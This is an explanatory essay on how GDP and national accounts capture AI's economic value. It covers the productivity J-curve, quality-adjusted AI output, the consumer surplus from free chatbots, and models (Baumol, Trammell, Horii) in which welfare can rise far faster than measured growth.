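Big technologies have often taken years to raise productivity. The Economist notes that factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their floor plans around electric power. Personal computers also brought disappointing gains for years before retailers used them to reorganise logistics and inventory.

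In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that official figures make this delay look worse than it is. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain workers, reorganise departments and develop new processes. This work is investment, but the national accounts mostly don't count it as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the business around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so productivity appears to fall by 10%, even though the ten workers are building something valuable. If the same 100 workers later produce $12 million a year, productivity appears to jump by a third, because the accounts never recorded the investment behind the gain. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

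Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software had been counted.

### How to tell a delay from a small effect

Believers in the J-curve could use it to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the gains are still to come. National productivity figures can't yet show whether they are right, because while AI is involved in only a few per cent of working hours, the figures will change little whether its eventual effect is large or small.

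Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026). The executives reported that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The J-curve predicts this gap if firms are building capabilities that the accounts don't record, but the gap could also arise because executives overestimate a technology they have just paid for.

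Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, and whether AI investment starts to correlate with productivity gains. A widening gap between industries would be evidence of an AI effect but not proof, because productivity in the exposed industries might have grown faster anyway.

Comparing firms would be a stronger test. If the gains are only delayed, firms that reorganised early should see larger gains each year, and many others should now be spending heavily on retraining and new processes. If the effect is small, even firms that have used AI intensively for years will have gained little. The Economist cites a study in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. But executives in the same study used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so the result can't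 show how much firms gain once they change how they work.

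## How much of AI's value do the accounts miss?

National accounts can miss AI's value for two different reasons. The first is an error in measuring output. If a company improves its chatbot and charges the same price, customers get more for their money and real GDP should rise, but the accounts may not record the improvement. The second is that GDP excludes consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. If a student would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that is free, that $50 is consumer surplus. GDP leaves out this surplus on every product by design, which matters to anyone who treats GDP as a measure of welfare.

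### How statisticians count better products

When a product improves but its price stays the same, statisticians count this as a fall in price, a practice called quality adjustment. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a $1,000 laptop with one that is 25% better and costs the same. Buyers now get as much computing for $800 as they used to for $1,000, so the price index for laptops falls by 20%. If they spend the same amount on laptops as before, real output of laptops rises by 25%.

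The hard part is determining that the new laptop is 25% better. If both models are on sale at the same time, the gap between their prices shows how much buyers value the improvement. Otherwise, statisticians can use a hedonic method, which uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed. This works poorly when the features that matter keep changing. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics long ruled out the method for smartphones for that reason and adopted it only in 2018.

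AI services change even faster. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that many AI systems get better through use and further training while their price stays the same. AI that a firm builds for itself has no price, so statisticians often value it at cost. In an example from Brookings' *Counting AI*, a model becomes twice as useful while its recorded cost stays flat, so measured real output doesn't change.

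### AI output at constant quality

Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates what US AI output would be if statisticians adjusted it fully for quality. The estimate starts with the electricity that AI data centres use. Each type of chip draws a known amount of power, so the electricity use and the mix of chips together show how many hours the chips worked. Multiplying those hours by each chip's rental price gives total spending on AI computing.

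| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing done, as a number of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

Spending grew about 2.4-fold each year. Computing grew faster, about 3.1-fold, because newer chips do more for each dollar. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated spending from chip sales. That estimate grew faster, especially in 2024, but it covers the whole world.

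AI companies use this computing to train new models and to run existing ones (inference). They keep the split mostly secret, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed that half goes to each.

For inference, they built a price index from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They sorted the models into tiers by capability. Each month they compared the lowest price in each tier with that tier's lowest price a month earlier. The price of a token, roughly a fragment of a word, fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94%, or about 16-fold.

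If people spend 2.44 times as much on something whose price has fallen 16-fold, the quantity they buy grows by:

2.44 × 16 ≈ 39 times

Training output grew more slowly, by a factor of almost nine. It grew because computing increased 3.1-fold and because the better training methods that researchers find every year cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds.

Korinek and McKelvey averaged the two with equal weights and concluded that quality-adjusted AI output grew by nearly 2,300% a year. Chain-weighting, the method used for GDP, gives very large increases less influence and would put growth at about 1,750%. Both figures are far outside the historical range of economic statistics.

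### Why this growth hardly shows in GDP

Because prices are falling, most of the growth in AI output doesn't show up in AI's share of GDP. A sector's share depends on what customers spend, and spending on AI computing rose only 2.4-fold while the output of inference rose 39-fold. That spending came to about 0.7% of US GDP in 2025. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. Each generation delivered the same performance for so much less money that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest while its quality-adjusted output grew enormously.

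Official price indexes also fall much more slowly than the one Korinek and McKelvey built. They note that statistical agencies consider a quality-adjusted fall of 20% to 30% a year extreme, even for fast-moving technology.

Correcting the indexes would change GDP less than one might expect, because businesses buy most AI services as intermediate inputs. If a law firm's AI service became twice as good at the same price, a correct index would double both the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs, and the two changes would cancel out in GDP. Any extra legal work would count as the law firm's output, which statisticians already try to measure.

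As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into final output. A rough calculation that covers only purchases counted as final output gives much less. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, cites an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on generative AI from the main companies in 2025, which is less than 0.05% of US GDP. If official statistics had missed the whole 16-fold price fall, correcting them would add at most 0.05% × 2.8, or 0.14 percentage points, to US growth. (The 2.8 is the natural logarithm of 16, used because the price change is so large.) The same calculation for training, which counts as investment, gives about 0.3 points for 2025. Exports of AI services would add some more.

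Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that the error yet changes headline growth much. Earlier research found that mismeasurement of the internet and other digital technology was real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. They worry that future AI could be different. The gains from better chips and free websites were limited by what people could do with them, but AI that replaces workers would not have this limit.

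They also suggest that customers may start comparing the price of AI with a human wage instead of with the price of last year's model. The price might then stop falling, and the growth in AI output would start to appear in GDP, perhaps suddenly. This would probably happen only if computing power stayed scarce. If many companies could sell the same AI worker, competition would push its price towards the cost of running it, regardless of what a human would charge.

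### Are benchmark gains worth as much to users?

Anyone who wanted an answer of a given quality and bought it from the cheapest supplier did see the price fall by 94%. But 39 times as much output doesn't necessarily give users 39 times as much benefit. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains little from being able to buy 16 recipes for the same money. A firm may also use a powerful model for a simple task that an older one could have done just as well.

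Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They also acknowledge that they combined an estimate of what AI computing costs with an index of what customers pay, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stay roughly constant. Their index also overstates the price fall for customers who stay with a more expensive supplier, because it follows the cheapest model in each tier.

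The index probably understates progress in one respect. It adds a new top tier only in the month after the tier appears, so it omits the gain from tasks that no earlier model could do at any price. For example, a lawyer who could not trust any model with a contract in 2024 but can in 2026 gains something that cheaper 2024 models would not have provided.

### A separate GDP for AI

Official statistics spread AI across cloud computing, software and other industries, so Korinek and McKelvey propose calculating "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island with no human residents. The island exports AI services to the human economy and imports electricity and human labour. Training a model counts as investment because the island will use the model to produce services later.

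For 2025 the calculation, in billions of dollars, is:

109.6 (training) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.3 (labour) ≈ 251

AI GDP was therefore about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. The estimate is rough. Korinek and McKelvey assumed, for example, that AI companies earn 1.5 times what they spend on computing for inference.

Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew more than 700-fold between 2023 and 2025. At 2023 prices, it would have reached $31 trillion, more than the output of the entire US economy in 2024. But nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure doesn't show that AI is worth as much as everything else Americans produce. Valuing the computers of 1998 at 1970 prices has the same flaw. The figure does show how quickly AI companies' capacity is growing.

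Korinek and McKelvey see policy as the main use for such accounts. A finance ministry that looked only at ordinary statistics might not notice that AI was becoming able to replace a large part of the workforce, whose wages provide much of its tax revenue. Anyone proposing to tax AI also needs to know how large the sector is. For that purpose, the unadjusted $250 billion is much more useful than the $31 trillion, since governments collect tax on actual revenue.

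### How free chatbots enter GDP

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures suggesting that about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users, or about 4%, had a standard paid subscription.

GDP can still include the cost of serving the other 96%. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international accounting rules, explains that companies recover the cost of a free product through something else they sell. If a company offers a free version to attract subscribers, the subscription price covers both versions. If advertisers fund a free service, they pass the cost on in the price of what they advertise. Household spending on those products therefore includes the cost of the free service, although the accounts don't show households consuming it.

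This reasoning fails if investors pay for the free service. Suppose an AI company rents $10 million of computing from a cloud company to serve free users and earns nothing from them. The cloud company's value added rises by $10 million, the AI company's falls by $10 million, and GDP doesn't change. Korinek and McKelvey avoid this problem by starting from the computing that AI companies use, whoever pays for it.

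GDP can even move in the wrong direction when a free product replaces a paid one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of WhatsApp, which largely replaced paid text messages. GDP recorded the fall in spending on texts but not what users gained. In principle, statisticians could treat the change as a fall in the price of messaging. The draft United Nations chapter describes this as straightforward if a free product directly replaces a paid one. If the free product does something new, the chapter leaves the gain out, because estimating it would require assumptions that are hard to justify.

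### Adding free products to growth

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three co-authors developed GDP-B to measure what GDP leaves out. The B stands for the benefits of new and free products. They ask how much money a household would need to be as well off without a free product as with it, and add that amount to the household's consumption.

Suppose a household's real consumption rises from $50,000 to $51,000, and in the same year it gains a new free service that it values at $500. Its ordinary consumption growth is 2%, but growth including the free service is 3%. The following year, the service adds to growth only if the household values it more.

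Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued Facebook through experiments in which participants could receive money for actually giving it up. They calculated that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US welfare growth between 2004 and 2017. Better smartphones added about 0.63 points, but that figure relies on a laboratory study of phone cameras at a Dutch university.

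An advantage of this method is that it measures the net benefit, because people who dislike advertisements or worry about what a company does with their data will accept less money to give up its service.

### What is a chatbot worth to its users?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same idea to chatbots, using two online surveys of American adults who use generative AI. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in exchange for one sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Respondents therefore didn't have to name a price themselves, which people find difficult.

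As the offer rises, more people accept. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers and used it to calculate the mean and the median (the payment that half of users would accept). They then multiplied the mean by 12 months and by the number of adult users.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 2,000 |
| Median payment for one month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Mean payment for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
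| Adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Part of the paper's text gives a different median for 2025, $2.27. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) reports an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion a year, from a late-2024 survey, and puts it at about 0.33% of US GDP. The 2026 figure is a little over half a per cent of GDP.

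Even if these totals are accurate, including them in GDP would have raised growth only slightly. The total rose by $56 billion between the two surveys, or about 0.2% of GDP, so counting all of it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth over that period.

### How reliable is the $172 billion?

The total depends heavily on a minority of users who value chatbots highly. If every user valued them at the median of $11.40 a month, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. According to the study, 12% of users would not give up chatbots for a month even for $500. Valued at exactly $500 each, these users account for $60 of the $124.50 mean.

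The researchers describe the $500 limit as conservative, because some people would want more. But it also makes the total somewhat arbitrary. Their curve falls so slowly at high prices that extending it to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200, and without any limit the mean would be infinite. The median doesn't depend on the limit. It also rose much more, from $0.52 in a small survey in December 2024 to $11.40 in March 2026, so the typical user clearly values chatbots more than before.

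The answers were also hypothetical, because respondents, unlike the Facebook participants, did not have to give anything up for money. People often misjudge what they would do. The researchers argue that this bias probably affected both surveys in the same way, which would make the increase more reliable than the level. They recruited participants through a website for online studies, whose members may be keener on technology than the average user.

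People usually name a higher figure when asked how much they would accept to give something up than when asked how much they would pay to keep it. Someone might refuse $500 to give up a chatbot but be unable or unwilling to pay $500 to keep it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about compensation because respondents already had access, which is a reasonable way to measure a loss of welfare. But market prices depend on what people will pay, so the $172 billion is not directly comparable with spending in GDP.

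Some of the value may already be in GDP. Almost half of the respondents in 2026 used AI for work, and they valued it more than the others did. If a designer wants $300 to give up AI because it helps her win more clients, GDP already includes the income from those clients.

A more basic objection is that every product gives its buyers a surplus. Mises Wire, which publishes free-market commentary, argues that people buy something only because it is worth more to them than its price, and that economists should not add this surplus to GDP. People would pay far more than their water bill to keep running water, for example. Adding the surplus from chatbots but not from water would make chatbots look more important than they are.

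The objection is a convincing reason not to compare $172 billion with GDP, which leaves out the surplus from everything else. It is a weaker reason not to use GDP-B to measure changes. The surplus from running water is huge, but in rich countries it hardly changes from year to year, so leaving it out has little effect on growth. The surplus changes most for new products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't dispute that GDP measures production, which is their reason for having another measure alongside it.

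### AI that changes how firms work

Both approaches start from something people buy or use. Coyle and Poquiz are more interested in changes that barely show up in purchases, because AI may alter how a firm works without much changing what it buys or sells. Input-output tables record which industries buy from which. If they had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown rising purchases of steam engines and rising sales of cotton, but not that people had stopped weaving at home and started working in factories. Seeing that would have required counts of factories and urban textile workers.

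Coyle and Poquiz give several current examples. The airline Qantas uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel, and the retailers Walmart and Target use it to forecast demand so that they run out of stock less often. If these changes raise output or save inputs, they appear in total factor productivity, but not as an effect of AI. Shoppers also benefit when products are in stock, and that benefit may not appear in any statistic.

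Recorded output could even fall as services improve. If a chatbot correctly tells worried patients that they don't need a doctor, clinics sell fewer appointments. The patients are just as healthy, and they have saved time and money. GDP falls, at least until the doctors do other work and the patients spend the money on something else. Coyle and Poquiz describe this as a known limitation of GDP as a measure of welfare. A better price index would not remove the fall, because there really are fewer appointments.

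For public services, the accounts may misstate output itself. Suppose an office spends $10 million a year processing benefit claims, then uses AI to process the same number twice as fast for $8 million. If statisticians value the office's output at cost and assume its productivity is constant, output appears to fall by a fifth, even though claimants get better service. Counting claims would fix part of the error but still miss the shorter wait.

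Coyle and Poquiz recommend asking what tasks workers do and how long each one takes. An occupational survey might show that a newspaper employs fewer journalists, for example, but not that those who remain now check AI's writing instead of writing routine articles themselves. Surveys of how people use their time could also show whether AI gives them more leisure, but these are currently infrequent and not closely linked to the production statistics.

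### Making AI visible in official statistics

The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules makes AI a distinct kind of software. It names the new category "computer software, including artificial intelligence" and encourages countries to report AI separately within it. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* explains that the rules treat AI as software because it is essentially a computer program and the accounts already included it under software without naming it.

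The new AI line will show only part of the AI economy, because it covers only AI software that a firm owns and uses for more than a year. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* places AI computing services with cloud computing, so a law firm's monthly AI subscription would not appear in the AI line. A robot with built-in AI counts as equipment. The value of AI software that firms develop for themselves is also uncertain, and Strassner's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* lists experimental estimates as a priority for future work.

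AI that improves with experience raises a further difficulty, because the same improvement could affect real output differently depending on whether a firm subscribes to the AI or owns it. If the firm subscribes, the working group wants statisticians to record the improvement as a fall in the subscription's price. If the firm owns the software, statisticians following the draft United Nations chapter would leave the improvement out of investment but could assume that the software will last longer.

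Other proposals would collect the missing information directly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* asks the US Census Bureau to add a question on how much each business spends on AI, including subscriptions and systems it develops itself. Brookings suggests an index of AI use based on how many tokens AI companies process for each industry and region. The companies already count tokens to bill customers, so the index could appear quickly, and it would also cover free use.

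But tokens are a poor measure of value. A model that solves a problem in 1,000 tokens is better than one that needs 10,000, yet switching to it would make the index fall. Brookings also proposes separate accounts for AI that would include the time it saves in unpaid housework. The draft United Nations chapter suggests a more modest account for free online services, valuing them at the cost of providing them. This account would show households consuming services that the main accounts attribute to advertisers, and statisticians could compile it without asking people how much money they would accept to give up the services.

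## Could life improve enormously while GDP growth stays slow?

Better price indexes and surveys of free products could correct some of what GDP misses about AI, but another problem would remain even if statisticians knew every price and quantity exactly. Real GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending, and those shares change as prices do. If people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever becomes abundant, GDP growth can slow while technological progress speeds up.

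The growth rates in the examples below compound continuously, so something that grows by 100% a year becomes about 2.7 times as large in a year, rather than doubling. Continuous compounding makes the weighted average exact at every moment.

### Baumol's effect

Suppose one product accounts for 10% of spending and its output grows by 100% a year, while the output of everything else grows by 1%. GDP growth is (0.10 × 100%) + (0.90 × 1%), or about 11%. Growth stays that high only if the product keeps its 10% share of spending. If its price falls faster than its output rises, total spending on it falls and so does its share. The table assumes that spending on the product falls by 20% a year relative to spending on everything else.

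| Year | Output of the fast-growing product | Its share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The product's output keeps doubling every year, but after 20 years this hardly affects GDP growth. GDP never becomes more than about 60% larger than it would be if everything grew by 1% a year.

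This is a version of Baumol's effect. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity rises, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, products with slow productivity growth take up more of their spending, and GDP growth falls.

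Baumol's effect doesn't by itself make GDP misleading. If people hardly want more of the abundant product, more of it hardly helps them, so slow GDP growth is a fair description of their gains.

Moll and Imas use the same effect to argue that bottlenecks could limit growth from AI. The usual reply is that AI and robots may eventually do everything, leaving no slow-growing human work to hold down average growth.

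### An example with full automation

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Philip Trammell gives an example in which machines make everything and growth still slows down. The economy starts with one good and later gains a new one. People consume everything they produce, and each person's utility is:

utility = ln(x₁) + x₂

Here x₁ is the quantity of the old good and x₂ the quantity of the new one. An extra unit of the old good adds 1/x₁ to utility, so it is worth less the more of it people have. An extra unit of the new good always adds 1.

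**Year 0.** Until now only the old good has existed, and its output has grown by 2% a year. When each person has one unit of it, a new technology fully automates production and makes the new good possible. The two goods cost the same to make. One more unit of either would add 1 to utility, so people have no reason yet to switch to the new good.

**Years 0 to 14.** Productivity rises by 30% a year for both goods. Beyond the first unit, each extra unit of the old good would add less than 1 to utility, so people take all their extra output as the new good. Over 14 years productivity rises by a factor of e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67, so each person ends up with one unit of the old good and 66 of the new one. GDP grows by 30% a year throughout.

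**After year 14.** Productivity now grows by 100% a year for the old good and stops growing for the new one. Each time the price of the old good halves, people buy twice as much of it, because doubling x₁ halves the value of an extra unit. Spending on the old good therefore stays at 1/67 of the total, and people keep buying 66 units of the new good. GDP growth is:

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5% a year

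That is less than the 2% before automation, even though productivity in the old good is rising faster than ever. Without the new good, GDP would have grown 30% a year until year 14 and 100% a year after that. The table compares the two cases, starting from a GDP of 1 and a utility of 0 in year 0.

| | GDP in year 14 | GDP in year 24 | Utility in year 14 | Utility in year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
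| With the new good | 67 | 77 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| Without it | 67 | 1.5 million | 4.2 | 14.2 |

By year 24, GDP is about 19,000 times larger in the economy without the new good, yet everyone there is worse off. Even with the old good growing by 100% a year, they would need more than 61 years to become as well off as people with the new good were in year 14. A government that cared only about growth could raise it from 1.5% to 100% a year by banning the new good.

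The 1.5% is a reasonable measure of what people gain in each year after year 14. A year's progress in the old good raises their utility by 1, as much as one extra unit of the new good would, and one unit is about 1.5% of the 67 units their total spending could buy. GDP growth is misleading only when used to choose between the two futures. The example therefore shows that the better future can have slower growth, but not that GDP misses rapid gains as they happen.

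### Why new goods might grow slowly

The result depends on the new good eventually growing more slowly than the old one. Trammell suggests two reasons this might be common. A larger range of products spreads researchers more thinly, so each product improves more slowly. Firms also make new products in small quantities at first, which slows progress wherever they learn by producing.

In the simplest version of the first reason, a fixed number of researchers divide their time equally among n goods, and the output of each good grows by 5/n per cent a year. GDP grows by 5 per cent a year with one good and by 1 per cent with five, although people would rather have five. Trammell acknowledges that many recent products, such as semiconductors, have grown faster than old ones such as live music. New goods could therefore raise measured growth instead of lowering it.

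### How the example differs from other problems with GDP

People who raise Baumol's effect as an objection to explosive growth usually have in mind goods machines cannot make, such as handmade crafts. In Trammell's example, machines can make everything, but growth slows because the technology that automates production also creates something people would not otherwise have had.

The example also differs from cases where GDP fails to count consumer surplus. The new good first appears at a price just high enough that nobody wants it, so there is no surplus for a survey to measure at that point. Its price then falls gradually, and accurate statistics can record each drop.

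A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, illustrated uncounted surplus with a hypothetical pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill were expensive at first and slowly became cheap, people would spend heavily on it and GDP would rise sharply. If it were almost free from the first day, it would add little to GDP, even though it would benefit people at least as much. A survey of what people would pay for the pill could correct this undercount, but no survey would remove the slowdown in Trammell's example.

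Chain-weighted GDP can also depend on the path an economy took to its current output. In another of Trammell's examples, food output grows by 5% a year, and then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1%. People already have plenty of food, so they spend more and more on quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, GDP drops. People then have as much food as if quartets had never existed, but their recorded GDP is lower.

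GDP growth and improvements in people's lives can diverge because rich and poor people divide their spending differently. A starving person, for example, spends a much larger share of income on food than a billionaire does. If everyone had the same tastes and, at given prices, divided their spending in the same way whether rich or poor, GDP growth would match the growth of a suitable measure of utility, whichever route the economy took. Life could not then improve enormously while GDP growth stayed slow. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, say economists have understood this problem since the 1970s but commonly ignore it.

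### Is past growth still a guide?

In a comment on Trammell's post, Jess Riedel argued that the result requires neither automation nor the invention of a new good. In Riedel's version, people could always make both goods, and productivity in each grows at a constant rate. People buy only one good until they have enough of it that the other becomes worth its cost, then gradually shift their spending to the other.

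For example, suppose productivity grows by 10% a year for the old good and 2% a year for the new one. GDP grows by 10% a year until people start buying the new good, by about 6% a year 35 years later, and by about 3% after a century. Growth slows even though productivity keeps growing at the same rate for each good. If automation tripled both rates, GDP growth would fall towards 6% instead of 2%.

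Riedel concludes that this is still Baumol's effect and comes from the shape of people's preferences. If so, there is no particular reason to expect gains from AI to affect GDP differently from earlier gains, and past experience remains a reasonable guide. Riedel expects advanced AI to bring rapid GDP growth, as long as some people have very ambitious goals, such as exploring other galaxies, and so never run out of uses for more output.

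Trammell was willing to call the mechanism "basically Baumol", and added "new goods" to the post's title to make clear that automation alone doesn't produce it. Trammell agrees that GDP growth would reliably rise if AI only made the economy follow its existing path faster. But the same technology could also change which products people make, in which case it would not be a coincidence if spending shifted at the time of automation.

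Riedel replied by asking what product people could never make without full automation, even with unlimited time. Trammell's example also works with a product that people could eventually make without full automation, as long as it would take them long enough. AI could bring forward a product that people would not otherwise have made for centuries, and the effect on growth within the lifetimes of people alive today would be much the same.

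Riedel is probably right that what people want matters more than whether a product is new. But nobody has observed what people want when they are a thousand times richer. Trammell notes that 25 years of growth at 30% a year would make the economy about a thousand times larger, a bigger change than going from subsistence to a middle-class life. Past spending is a good guide to what people will want over the first few doublings of income, but a much weaker one after that.

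Even so, in the 2025 post Trammell called it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually make the world economy grow faster than the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian countries sustained. In 2026 Trammell gave a physical reason to take far higher rates seriously. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so machines that build copies of themselves might also multiply extremely fast. If people kept investing a fixed share of output in such machines, and didn't move their spending towards slower-growing products, GDP could grow at a similar pace.

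### Why today's prices don't solve the problem

If changing weights are the problem, one possible fix is to value all future output at today's prices. Wentworth's essay, *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), shows how much growth at old prices can differ from growth at new prices after a technological breakthrough. In its example, people buy three units of apples and three of brass in one year, all at $1 per unit. By the next year, a new technique has cut the price of brass to $0.10, and people buy 15 units of brass and still three of apples.

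| Prices used | Value of first-year output | Value of second-year output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $6.00 | $18.00 | 200% |
| Second year | $3.30 | $4.50 | 36% |

Chain-weighting gives about 102%.

Wentworth asked why US real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though a laptop or a smartphone with maps of most of the world would have cost at least a hundred times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made one. Wentworth argued that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, because goods that become very cheap get almost no weight at recent prices.

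This explanation applies better to GDP measured at fixed recent prices than to the official US figures. Those figures are chain-weighted, as Wentworth acknowledges, so later price falls don't reduce the growth that extra computers added each year. He still found a similar long-run pattern, because rapid progress in one industry raises growth for only a few years before lower prices reduce that industry's weight in GDP.

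Giving cheap goods a low weight in GDP is often correct. It is a problem only when the weight doesn't reflect how much people benefit. One commenter gave the example of wine made in 2058, which nobody can buy at any price before then but which may cost a few dollars afterwards. Nobody would call that a revolution, even though the price will have fallen from infinity. The commenter also showed that if people always spend the same fractions of their income on each good, GDP growth tracks utility however far prices fall.

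Valuing today's output at earlier prices can give absurd results. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and that factories now make almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At the 1949 price, they would be worth about $10²⁴, roughly ten billion times the world's economic output. (Riedel's own total, an octillion dollars, is a thousand times too high.) People benefit from cheap transistors, but by far less than that, since most are used for things nobody would have paid $1,000 per transistor to do.

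Valuing future output at today's prices would have the same flaw. If AI made one expensive product almost free, output of that product could grow a billionfold and dominate the total. This method also can't value products that don't exist yet, because they have no price today.

Wentworth later added that GDP at 1960 prices would not measure well-being either, but thought it would show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagreed, arguing that if someone found a way to make caviar cheaply and built a car that ran on it, GDP at last year's prices might grow enormously while the world looked much the same.

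One could instead list everything the economy makes today and ask how many copies of that list a future economy could afford. Riedel points out that this measure would eventually grow only as fast as output of the slowest-growing product on the list. If AI made everything except concerts almost free, concerts would account for almost the entire cost of the list. This is a stronger form of Baumol's effect, because the list includes the same number of concerts even if people lose interest in them.

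### How a steady flow of new goods can produce exponential growth

Spending can keep moving from old products to new ones indefinitely. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) shows that GDP can then grow at a constant percentage rate even if no single product does. This requires that new products keep arriving, that each product become cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and that people spend only a limited amount on very old products.

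In Horii's simplest example, one new medicine arrives every period. Each medicine costs $2 in its first period, $1 in its second, and nothing after that. Producers make one unit of it in the first period, two in the second, and three in every later period.

| Medicine | Output last period | Output this period | Price this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | – | 1 | $2 |
| One period old | 1 | 2 | $1 |
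| Two periods old | 2 | 3 | $0 |
| Older | 3 | 3 | $0 |

At this period's prices, this period's output is worth $4 and last period's is worth $1, so real growth is 300% every period. After ten periods GDP is about a million times larger, although the only change is that ten more medicines have become available. Growth is this high because prices fall so steeply. Using the previous period's prices would give a different but still constant rate.

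Horii's full model is less extreme. Researchers invent the same number of products each year, and each product's productivity rises more and more slowly as it ages. GDP growth settles at:

g = β × (ψ − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

Here β is how fast productivity rises for a brand-new product, and ψ measures how much past improvements help producers make further ones. If ψ were 1, every product would improve at a constant rate forever. ε is the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%. Growth stays positive only if ψ is greater than ε, because otherwise people spend too much on old products that hardly improve. Horii uses β = 4%, ψ = 0.9 and ε = 0.8 in a simulation, which gives growth of 4% × 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 2% a year.

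The formula doesn't include the number of new products per year. If researchers became 10% more productive, they would eventually invent 10% more products every year, but GDP growth would rise only temporarily and then return to 2%, because there would also be proportionally more existing products to compare the new ones with. In the model, people benefit from every new product, so their utility would keep rising faster even after GDP growth had returned to normal. Horii notes that this depends on the model's simple assumptions. If more research also made existing products improve faster, as AI might, GDP growth would stay higher.

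### Steady growth can mean very different gains

Horii measures how much better off people become by how much money someone today would need, at today's prices and with only today's products, to be as well off as people in the future. This amount grows faster than GDP. In the model, people can get only a limited benefit from any one product, so eventually no amount of money is enough. With the values above, that happens in less than 200 years, during which GDP would grow about 55-fold. Horii compares this to asking whether you would go back to the early 19th century if you could be as rich as you liked but had no modern medicine.

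This example shows more clearly than Trammell's two-good example how life could improve enormously while growth stays slow. GDP grows by 2% a year throughout, but the gains become so large that no amount of money could match them. The result holds only if there is a limit to how much people can benefit from existing products. Such a limit is plausible for food or antibiotics, but less obvious for products such as land or personal services.

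The same steady growth can also occur without any improvement. In another version of Horii's model, people lose interest in products as they age, as they do with fashion. They keep moving their spending to newer products, and GDP keeps growing, but their utility stays the same. Advertising that makes new products seem better than they are would raise GDP growth.

Trammell thinks a model of roughly this kind helps to explain why growth in the richest countries has been nearly constant since families became smaller. Anyone can now open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. Trammell notes that a study by James Bessen found that as several important categories of goods became more abundant, their share of GDP first rose and then fell. This supports the idea that people shift their spending away from old products, but it doesn't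 show that such shifts account for most growth.

### What a smooth GDP line says about technology

US GDP per person has grown at a very stable rate since about 1830. Some people conclude that AI will not cause a sudden jump, since electricity and computers didn't. Wentworth objects that a smooth GDP line is almost no evidence of whether technology advances smoothly, because GDP's weights keep shifting towards whatever has changed least.

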